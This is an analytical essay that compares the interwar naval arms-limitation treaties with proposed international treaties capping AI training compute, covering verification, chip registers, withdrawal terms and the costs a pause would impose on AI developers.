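Few existing cruisers were close to the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed, and it did not limit how many navies could build. Navies soon built new cruisers to the 10,000-ton limit as a matter of course, since a smaller ship would have been weaker than its rivals. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, blamed the conference for making one important class of warship larger and more heavily armed.

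Japan took the most advantage of this. Its heavy cruisers were faster than the American ones, had a longer range and carried more guns, and its navy meant them to stand in for the battleships it could not have. By Hoffman's count, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction by 1927, compared with 155,000 for the United States. Britain tried building smaller cruisers, hoping others would do the same, but the Americans and Japanese did not. In the early 1930s the First Lord of the Admiralty announced a switch to larger cruisers, as Time's *The Commons* reported.

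Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, counts the warships that each power laid down or paid for between the conference and the start of 1929: 125 for Japan, 119 for France, 82 for Italy, 74 for Britain and 11 for the United States. Walsh, a senator who had campaigned for a bigger fleet, used these numbers to argue that America had disarmed alone. His totals give a submarine the same weight as a cruiser and omit the many destroyers that the United States still had from the war. They show that four of the five signatories kept building warships in large numbers.

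Aircraft carriers gained more from the treaty than any other class of ship. The United States turned two battlecruisers it would otherwise have had to scrap into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*. Admirals had not planned this. The American navy's General Board, which advised on what to build, requested new carriers throughout the 1920s but ranked them last among its priorities and the modernization of old battleships first. Hoffman argues that the two big American carriers would not have existed without the treaty. The navy used them to learn how to fight with aircraft, and that experience mattered far more in the Pacific war than a few extra battleships would have.

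Old battleships took some of the money as well. The United States modernized its own so thoroughly that Britain complained.

This shift consumed only part of the saving. British spending on new ships tripled between 1922 and 1927, but part of that paid for the two permitted battleships, and even the 1927 peak was well below the £15 million to £19 million a year that Britain had set aside for new ships from 1910 to 1914, according to Hansard's *New construction*. Japan is stronger evidence, because it shifted its effort to smaller ships most eagerly and still spent only about a third as much on new ships in the later 1920s as in 1921. Developers could partly offset a compute cap with better algorithms, so any lesson drawn for such a cap should separate how far competition shifts from how much spending shifts with it.

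### Cheating on tonnage

Governments had no right to inspect one another's navies, so at first they trusted one another to comply. When a British minister was asked in 1924 whether other countries were breaking the rules, he replied that he "must assume" they were carrying them out (Hansard, 1924).

The signatories did not always keep to the limits. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. A well-known example is the *Mogami*, which Japan announced as an 8,500-ton ship. Italy's *Gorizia* was also well over the 10,000-ton limit, as the British found when it put in to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each exceeded the carrier limit by about 3,000 tons.

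These violations were small enough for foreign navies to miss. No navy is known to have hidden an extra ship. The extra weight allowed a cruiser more armor, fuel or guns, but Hoffman finds no sign that it decided any battle. Japan's early night victories around Guadalcanal came from better training, tactics and weapons.

The *Yamato*, a Japanese battleship of about 72,000 tons, was legal, although people often cite it as the worst violation of the treaty. Japan began designing it in 1934, the year it gave notice of withdrawal, and laid the keel in 1937, after the treaty had expired. The treaty restricted building but not design, so Japan could have its plans ready when the limits ended.

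### Geneva, 1927

President Coolidge tried to close the cruiser gap by inviting the other signatories to a conference in Geneva in June 1927. France and Italy declined. Britain said it needed about 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes and was content for most to be small. The United States wanted fewer but larger ones, because it had few overseas bases and its ships would have to cross the Pacific. Hughes had avoided an argument over what each navy needed in 1921 by starting from the navies' existing strength. The Geneva delegates had no such starting point, and after six weeks they went home without an agreement.

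Three American companies paid William Shearer, a publicist who argued for a big navy, $25,000 to attend the 1927 Geneva talks. They were Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and the owner of New York Shipbuilding. At Geneva he gave reporters and naval officers material hostile to the British position and to the talks in general. The public learned of the arrangement in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for more than $250,000 that he said they still owed him. President Hoover denounced the companies, and a Senate committee held hearings. The companies maintained that they had sent him only to observe.

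Shearer liked to claim credit for the failure, but he probably made little difference. Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers before he arrived, and the admirals on both sides needed no encouragement. The affair is more useful as evidence of who stood to lose from naval limits, which saved governments money by taking orders away from shipyards. The yards therefore had good reason to want the talks to fail. A pause in AI would divide companies in a similar way, since developers might save money that their suppliers of chips and data centers would lose.

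### London, 1930

Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, settled the main points with the United States before the next conference. He later told the Commons that little progress had been possible until the two countries agreed, according to Hansard. The London treaty of April 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also put off the building of replacement battleships until the end of 1936, though the Washington treaty would have allowed it from 1931. France and Italy would not accept the new tonnage limits.

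The treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers late, so that Japan would keep about 70 percent in that class until the treaty ran out. Hoffman says the treaty capped strength at roughly existing levels, with few real reductions. He still thinks it helped the United States, because Japan had been catching up in these classes and had to stop.

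The Senate approved the treaty but rejected an amendment from Walsh calling for the United States to build most of what the treaty allowed. The treaty's supporters promised to help bring the navy up to treaty strength, but Hoover, who was president until March 1933, did not request any new ships.

### The split in the Japanese navy

The treaty divided Japan's naval officers into two camps. The "treaty faction" shared the view of Kato Tomosaburo, who had died in 1923, that Japan could not win a building race and was safer with limits. He had told colleagues that Japan gained from holding the stronger powers to a ratio, even an unequal one. The "fleet faction" followed Kato Kanji, who had opposed him at Washington and was chief of the naval general staff by 1930. Kato Kanji objected to the London terms and resigned after the government overruled him.

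For a short time the treaty faction seemed to have won. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's government was committed to the treaty and to cutting spending, and naval building fell to its lowest level since the war. But an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi in November 1930, and he died the next year. The army seized Manchuria in September 1931. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. The navy minister, Osumi Mineo, then forced the leading supporters of the treaties into retirement.

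The financial argument for limits changed too. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) recounts that in 1922 Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo told parliament the conference would let Japan cut military spending and have "a little surplus for the future". During the 1930s slump, officials began to describe warships as a source of work and profit. A rear admiral who handled the navy's accounts argued that cutting its budget would damage industry, and said private firms had received 153 million yen from shipbuilding and munitions in 1934. The navy's share of government spending rose from 15 percent in 1931 to more than 25 percent in 1936. Takahashi, by then finance minister, tried to hold military spending down, and rebel soldiers killed him in February 1936.

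Roosevelt also saw building warships as a way to reduce unemployment. In 1933 he took $238 million from a relief fund to build 32 warships. The wish to save money had helped bring about the Washington treaty, but governments with idle shipyards and millions out of work could see naval spending as a benefit.

### Japan leaves

By August 1934 Japan had indicated that it was dissatisfied with its ratio. The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* predicted a renewed race to build ships costing £6 million to £7 million each. In talks in London that autumn, Japan asked for the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, and both refused. On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, so the treaty would lapse at the end of 1936.

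Japan's leaders still knew that the American economy was larger than their own, but Maurer and Maurer argue that these leaders had changed their minds about what this meant. Kato Tomosaburo had assumed that the United States would outbuild Japan if the two competed. His successors saw that the United States had turned inward during the Depression and had not even built up to the treaty limits. They concluded that America's wealth would not matter if its politicians were unwilling to spend it on warships.

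A last conference met in London in December 1935, but Japan's delegation walked out the following month when the other powers again refused it naval equality. Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, which limited the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships. It kept the battleship limit at 35,000 tons but let the signatories exceed it if a country outside the treaty built something bigger. They used that provision in 1938 to raise the limit to 45,000 tons because Japan would not say what it was building.

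Japan left the treaty by the procedure it had signed, which required two years' notice. This gave everyone time to prepare, but it also meant the other powers had to keep to the limits for two years while knowing they would end.

### The building surge and the overhang argument

After 1936 the navies' building programs were far larger than the 1916 program. Congress raised the permitted size of the American fleet by about 23 percent in May 1938 and by a further 70 percent in July 1940. By 1944 the authorized tonnage of combat ships was almost five times what the treaties had allowed, according to Walsh.

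Some people who discuss AI pauses see this surge as an example of overhang, in which a pause delays a race and makes it more intense when it comes. If the treaty caused the surge through overhang, building should have jumped soon after the limits ended, mostly in the types of ship they had restricted. The pause should also have left shipyards able to build more than they otherwise could have.

The timing suggests that the treaty's expiry did not cause the rise in naval spending. Britain approved its main rearmament plan in November 1935, more than a year before the treaty expired. The plan provided for seven capital ships, four carriers and five cruisers a year, according to *Naval Programmes of New Construction*. Time reported that early in 1936 the Admiralty was already asking for $51.5 million on top of the $345 million in the budget. The American navy did not reach its treaty limits in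 destroyers and submarines until the 1938 fiscal year, according to *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, so those limits were not holding it back when they ended in 1936. The largest increase came in July 1940, a few weeks after Germany defeated France.

Wartime construction also did not focus on battleships, which had faced the strictest limits. The United States finished only ten new ones during the war, compared with well over a hundred carriers, most of them small escort vessels. It also built huge numbers of destroyers, submarines and landing craft. It needed these ships to fight in two oceans, and would have needed them whether or not anyone had stopped building battleships in 1922.

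The pause probably reduced the shipyards' capacity, as Beatty had feared in 1921, because an industry without orders loses skilled workers. In 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorized building up to the treaty limits. Time reported that the program would take seven years and cost between $750 million and $1 billion.

The treaties did, however, have a smaller effect that resembles overhang. Battleships wear out, and the treaties delayed replacements that navies would otherwise have started gradually from 1931, so many were due together at the end of 1936. Aircraft, whose development the treaties did not limit, had improved in the meantime. Designers had also improved engines, armor and guns, which made the first new battleships much better than the ones they replaced, and navies ordered several at once. The pause can explain some of this bunching in the late 1930s, but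 not a fleet five times the treaty size.

The more serious danger in the naval case was that Japan resumed building quickly and the United States slowly. By 1939 the Americans had more ships under construction than Japan, but most would not be ready for years. A Japanese government paper of September 1941, quoted by Costlow, predicted that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Japan's leaders had a temporary advantage and attacked before they lost it. An AI agreement that ended with one side ready to train and the other still assembling its chips might carry a similar risk, even if neither had built up unusual capacity.

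### Critics and defenders

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, draws five lessons from the treaty. Arms control usually confirms decisions that governments have already made. The capacity to build weapons matters as much as the weapons a country already has. Agreements do not necessarily make hostile powers friendlier, and they move competition into whatever they do not limit. They also create habits of restraint that can leave a country too weak to deter an attack.

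Japan and Britain accepted limits largely because they believed that American yards could outbuild theirs. Part of the competition moved to cruisers, but Japan's budgets show that limits can still save a great deal of money when this happens.

The first lesson, that the treaty only recorded what governments had already decided, is hard to reconcile with the last, which blames the treaty for how little they built afterwards. Costlow would answer that the treaty itself created expectations. British admirals hesitated to ask for carriers while politicians were hoping for further reductions, and American leaders held back partly because they feared starting an arms race. That is plausible, but it means the treaty did change behavior, which weakens the first lesson.

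Hoffman defends the treaties, arguing that they restrained Japan, the only Pacific power that wanted to build more warships, while the United States gave up almost nothing because Congress would not have paid for more ships. He calculates that without an agreement Japan would have had 55 percent of American capital-ship strength instead of 60, which he considers a small difference. Aggression by Japan, Germany and Italy, not the end of the limits, finally persuaded the democracies to rearm.

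His case is the more convincing on money and on the 1920s. The three largest naval powers laid down no capital ships for almost fifteen years, apart from the two battleships allowed to Britain, and Japan's spending on new warships fell by two-thirds. His case is less convincing on the 1930s, because it treats American reluctance to build as fixed and without effect on Japan. Maurer and Maurer show that Japanese officers were watching that reluctance closely. They attribute the treaty to liberal politics at home combined with American leadership, and its end to the weakening of both.

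On their account, the savings helped undermine the agreement. The only punishment for leaving was the prospect of a race against American shipyards. The United States could have kept that threat alive by building up to its limits and maintaining its yards, but it would have had to spend some of what it saved. It chose to save the money, and by 1934 Japan no longer took the threat seriously.

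## Draft treaties that would cap AI training the way 1922 capped tonnage

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty as an AI counterpart to the naval limits, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people can do so safely, which the drafters think could take decades. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

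Unlike the naval treaty, the AI draft does not promise to save governments money. Its drafters say its drawbacks include costs to industry and financial markets, forgone benefits of AI, and the loss of America's technological lead. They expect governments to accept these drawbacks only if they come to fear human extinction.

### Three thresholds

The draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP was stricter than common practice in 2025, when between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

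Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Smaller runs need no permission, and the technical body can exempt safe uses such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

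A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Many existing models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so no treaty could withdraw them from use. The draft lets people go on using them but not improve them much. The 1922 treaty similarly allowed each old battleship to gain up to 3,000 tons in modernization. That was about 9 percent of the maximum for a new battleship, and the post-training limit is 10 percent of the limit for new models. But the draft applies the post-training limit to each run, so a developer could try to improve a model through several smaller runs. Inspectors could refuse runs above 10²² FLOP but would not see those below that size.

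The 2023 proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already used the 10²⁴ figure and would also have regulated models from 10²¹ FLOP upward. It would have banned developing, possessing or using models above the cap. By 2025 such a ban would have meant withdrawing dozens of models, some of them already on private computers around the world. The later draft lets existing models stay in use, much as the naval powers kept most of their modern ships.

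### Sixteen chips for a week

Under the 2025 draft, anyone may own chips with the combined power of sixteen H100s without supervision. The drafters chose this number so that the owner could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it uses 16-bit numbers, and a week has 604,800 seconds:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 9.7 × 10²¹

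This is just short of 10²², so the claim is right, but the calculation assumes the chips run at full speed. In practice, they spend much of their time waiting for data. The drafters assume half speed but use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so they get almost the same answer, 7.3 days. With 16-bit numbers at half speed, the run would take about two weeks.

Number format affects the treaty because 8-bit operations are less precise than 16-bit ones and use fewer computing resources. If two 8-bit operations counted as one 16-bit operation, a developer could perform twice as many under the same cap by switching to 8-bit. The draft prevents this by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The naval negotiators needed a similar rule when they defined standard displacement. The 2023 proposal specifies 32-bit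 operations but gives no rule for converting other formats.

### A register of chips

Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty for its list of ships and as a precedent for setting a limit below what the signatories already have, exchanging inventories and giving notice of replacements.

The draft's closest equivalent to a list of named ships is a register of chips. A list of named models would be much less useful than one of ships, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and rename it. Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit into a declared facility and report the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where possible. It must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Companies can keep their chips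 and continue to run existing models on them.

The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onward. This looks feasible because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to print them, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory. The United States and China could jointly limit annual production so that nobody stockpiles chips for a sudden return to training. Hughes had failed to get a comparable ban on stockpiling ship parts into the naval treaty.

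### What inspectors could find

Large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed and power, which is 700 watts for each H100, excluding cooling and other equipment. The last column gives the drafters' judgment of how hard each cluster would be to find.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for the chips | Chance of finding it |
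|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 70 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | 7 megawatts | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | 70 kilowatts | Hard |
| 16 | 2 years | About two centuries | 11 kilowatts | Very hard |

A site with 100,000 chips needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Its operator might disguise it as another heavy user of electricity, so the drafters suggest sending inspectors to aluminum smelters and desalination plants. A cluster of 1,000 chips is much harder to detect from its power use, so the authorities would have to go through sales records, interview technicians and rely on informers. The drafters' timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although the treaty text gives countries 120 days to register everything.

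Sales records also leave out smuggled chips. The drafters think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Anyone who gathered 10,000 of these in one place could exceed the draft's training limit in little more than a day.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training a model or doing inference, which means running finished models for customers. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow connections between chips, which would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure power and network traffic, require a log of every job, and rerun some jobs to check the results against the log.

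Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognize. In this later stage, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Much of the computing is inference, used to generate the attempts.

Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually let inspectors do this work remotely. The drafters adopt an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop. Until then, either inspectors would have to be at the data centers or the chips would have to stay switched off. Unlike the naval treaty, which provided for no inspections, the AI draft would permanently station American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centers. Checks would be less intrusive at sensitive military and intelligence sites, although these would be an obvious place for a government to hide a forbidden project.

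### Inspections and force

If one country suspects another of hiding a site, it can request a challenge inspection. The suspected country must grant access within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year. Each inspection also needs the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The drafters expect both governments to keep spying on each other, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might reveal a secret data center, but they would not give inspectors access to it.

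Violators first face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved. The other signatories promise not to treat this as aggression. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil.

The naval powers could respond to cheating by building more ships, and they had years to do so. A data center with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft AI treaty's training limit in an afternoon, so other countries would need to act on earlier signs, such as missing chips or the expulsion of inspectors. The drafters also reject resuming the race as a response to cheating, because they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

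### Can FLOP do the work of tonnage?

A foreign navy could estimate a ship's tonnage by looking at it, but inspectors can't work out how much compute was used to train a model by examining the finished file. The file shows the number of parameters but not the amount of training text, so inspectors have to count the operations during training.

FLOP also becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that regulators using a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss quite capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that much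 of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, researchers make such estimates by placing models on a common capability scale and comparing their positions with the compute used to train them. They then estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

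At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap could do after one year what had previously taken six times as much compute, and after two years what had taken 36 times as much. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 would need fewer than 10²⁴ by the middle of 2029, within the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would delay that point until early 2031.

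These dates assume that a cap would not slow the search for better methods, but it probably would. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs. But progress can come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

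Warship designers also learned to build better ships within the treaty limits, but the power of a 35,000-ton battleship grew far less than sixfold a year.

One alternative is to limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on this measure. A developer would not go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Both more compute and better algorithms lower the loss, so this limit would not erode in the same way. But Kaplan points out that it would not cover reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Rival developers would also have to test their models on the same text and make sure none had trained on it.

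### Lower thresholds and restricted research

Both draft treaties allow for changes to the cap, on the expectation that a fixed one would weaken. The 2023 proposal called for a review at least once a year. Under the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay would be dangerous. The United States and China must both agree to keep the change after that. Anthropic has also moved toward a lower threshold for regulation. It described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported a California AI safety law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家. At a rate of sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about fifteen months of progress.

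Governments can't keep lowering the thresholds forever, because they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own without supervision. If that number had to fall sixfold a year, the limit of sixteen H100s would drop below three after one year and below half a chip after two. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but do not want governments to monitor them.

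They therefore propose to restrict research as well. Their draft covers research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread a training run across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they supervise, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This check would catch a careless researcher, but a government with a secret breakthrough would have no reason to use it in a supervised run.

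In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that preceded the draft, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. This is a serious weakness, because after two or three years the agreement would depend more on the research ban than on the compute cap. The naval treaty restricted building but not design, so it offers no guidance here.

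The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach to research. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. Nobody would need to police research, but anyone with a hidden cluster could use the best methods available.

LessWrong user backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for this plan, because if frontier models need less compute than people had assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that "most" Claude models might not include the largest ones, which could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That correction is fair, but under the draft's assumptions 10,000 hidden H100s could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months, and each improvement in efficiency reduces the number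 of chips needed. The disclosure makes secret projects look easier, but it does not show that the draft's cap of 10²⁴ was set too high, since the cap is a hundred times lower than Anthropic's figure.

### How much time a limit would buy

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a milder limit, under which companies would move compute from research on more capable models to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

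Their estimate is for moving compute between uses, whereas a treaty might stop the total from growing. Sevilla and Roldán, whom Scher and colleagues cite, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. If efficiency was also improving threefold a year, the combined effect would be equivalent to increasing compute about 13.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, only the threefold improvement would remain.

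Capability tends to rise by similar steps each time effective compute is multiplied by the same amount, so the two rates should be compared on a logarithmic scale:

log 3 ÷ log 13.5 ≈ 0.42

A freeze in compute looks like it would slow progress rather than halt it. Progress would continue at about 42 percent of its earlier speed, so a year's worth would take roughly two years and five months. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take about one year and ten months. A freeze would slow progress more if it also slowed the discovery of better algorithms, and less if compute has recently been growing more slowly than it was in 2024, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests.

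Limits of this kind also depend on reliable accounts of how companies use their chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report this use regularly and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any restriction on the resources for AI research needs such a system, even a rule that doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

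### Leaving the agreement

The proposals differ most in how a country could leave and what it would have to give up.

| | Naval treaty (1922) | Compute-cap proposal (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until at least the end of 1936 | No end date | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 2 years | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
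| Grounds for withdrawal | None needed | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Duties on leaving | None | None | Give up or disable large clusters and chip-making equipment | None |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data center once it had acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the data center was finished. The naval treaty's notice period was also comparable to the time needed to build a ship.

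Four months' notice would give much less protection against another signatory, because its data centers would already exist. Once its notice ran out, a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in twelve days. The other signatories would have time to prepare to resume training themselves, but little chance of stopping that run.

Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by making a departing country surrender its chips. The country could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These terms would discourage withdrawal, but they might also discourage countries from joining. Finke warns that signatories are more likely to break an agreement if they have too little freedom to leave it. A country that wanted to resume training would have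 good reason to do so secretly instead of giving notice and handing over its chips.

None of the eight treaties in Finke's survey specifies conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. For AI, Finke proposes that a new organization spend the first five years working out when it would be safe to relax the cap. Its conditions would have to address AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

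Conditions for lifting a cap are hard to write because some people would profit from meeting them and others from keeping them from being met. For example, a rule that lifted the cap after several years without serious AI incidents would give opponents of AI a reason to cause an incident. A fixed end date avoids this problem, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand.

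Finke treats relaxing the agreement as raising the cap in stages. But if algorithms keep improving, even an unchanged cap will loosen, because the same amount of compute will train more capable models. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after Finke's five years a developer could stay under the original cap and train a model that would have required 243 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, the model would have required nearly 7,800 times as much.

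## What a pause would save an AI developer and what it would cost

A government that canceled a half-built battleship in 1922 avoided most of the cost of finishing it. An AI developer that stopped training new models would still have to pay for many of its computers, which it rents under multiyear contracts. It would also risk losing customers, a risk navies did not face. A pause would leave a developer better off only if it reduced spending by more than it reduced revenue.

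### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). An operating loss is the amount by which a company's operating costs exceed its revenue. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026), and it does not measure how much cash the company used.

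The table compares OpenAI with its main rival, Anthropic. Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| 2026 | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($bn) | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 18% | Almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
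| Adjusted operating profit or loss ($bn) | −10.1 | −10.9 | About 2.2 | 2.5 |
| The same as a share of revenue | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

OpenAI's adjusted costs, calculated by adding its loss to its revenue, were about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, so the company lost more money. To break even on its third-quarter revenue, it would have had to cut its costs by 52 percent.

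OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of September. That was $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion a quarter, and with its third-quarter costs it would still lose $8.4 billion a quarter.

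Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to breaking even. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after share-based pay and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. As Dina notes, the two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. When a cloud partner sells its models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI sometimes counts only the part it receives.

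### Where the compute goes

According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion, four-fifths of the total, on computing for research and development. Its operating loss for those six months was $693 million. If it could have stopped all its research computing, stopped paying for it and kept every customer, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion.

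Final training runs probably account for only a small part of the $9.7 billion research bill. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The chips for a three-month run of that size would cost nearly $400 million at 2025 prices, or 4 percent of the bill, and even that overstates the cost of the run, because the chips would last for years. Ten such runs would come to less than half the bill. Anthropic's largest models may have taken more operations, but most of the money must have gone on other work, such as experiments and models that never reached customers.

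A ban on large training runs alone would save a developer little money, because it could keep its researchers busy with smaller experiments. A halt that also covered research would free most of the developer's computing.

### What a developer would still owe

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that was for Google's cloud. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The first figure is slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, and the second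 averages roughly $105 billion a year.

Some of these contracts are easier to leave than others, which are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

| Part of the bill | Amount | Could a pause free it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term compute | $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Mostly, as the agreements run out |
| SpaceX contract | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Yes, after 90 days' notice |
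| Commitments with exit rights or conditions not yet met | $213.8 billion | Perhaps |
| All other commitments | $681.6 billion | Only if the supplier agrees |
| Compute deals with no fixed dollar amount | An estimated $150 billion to $175 billion, on top of the $895.4 billion | Depends on the terms |

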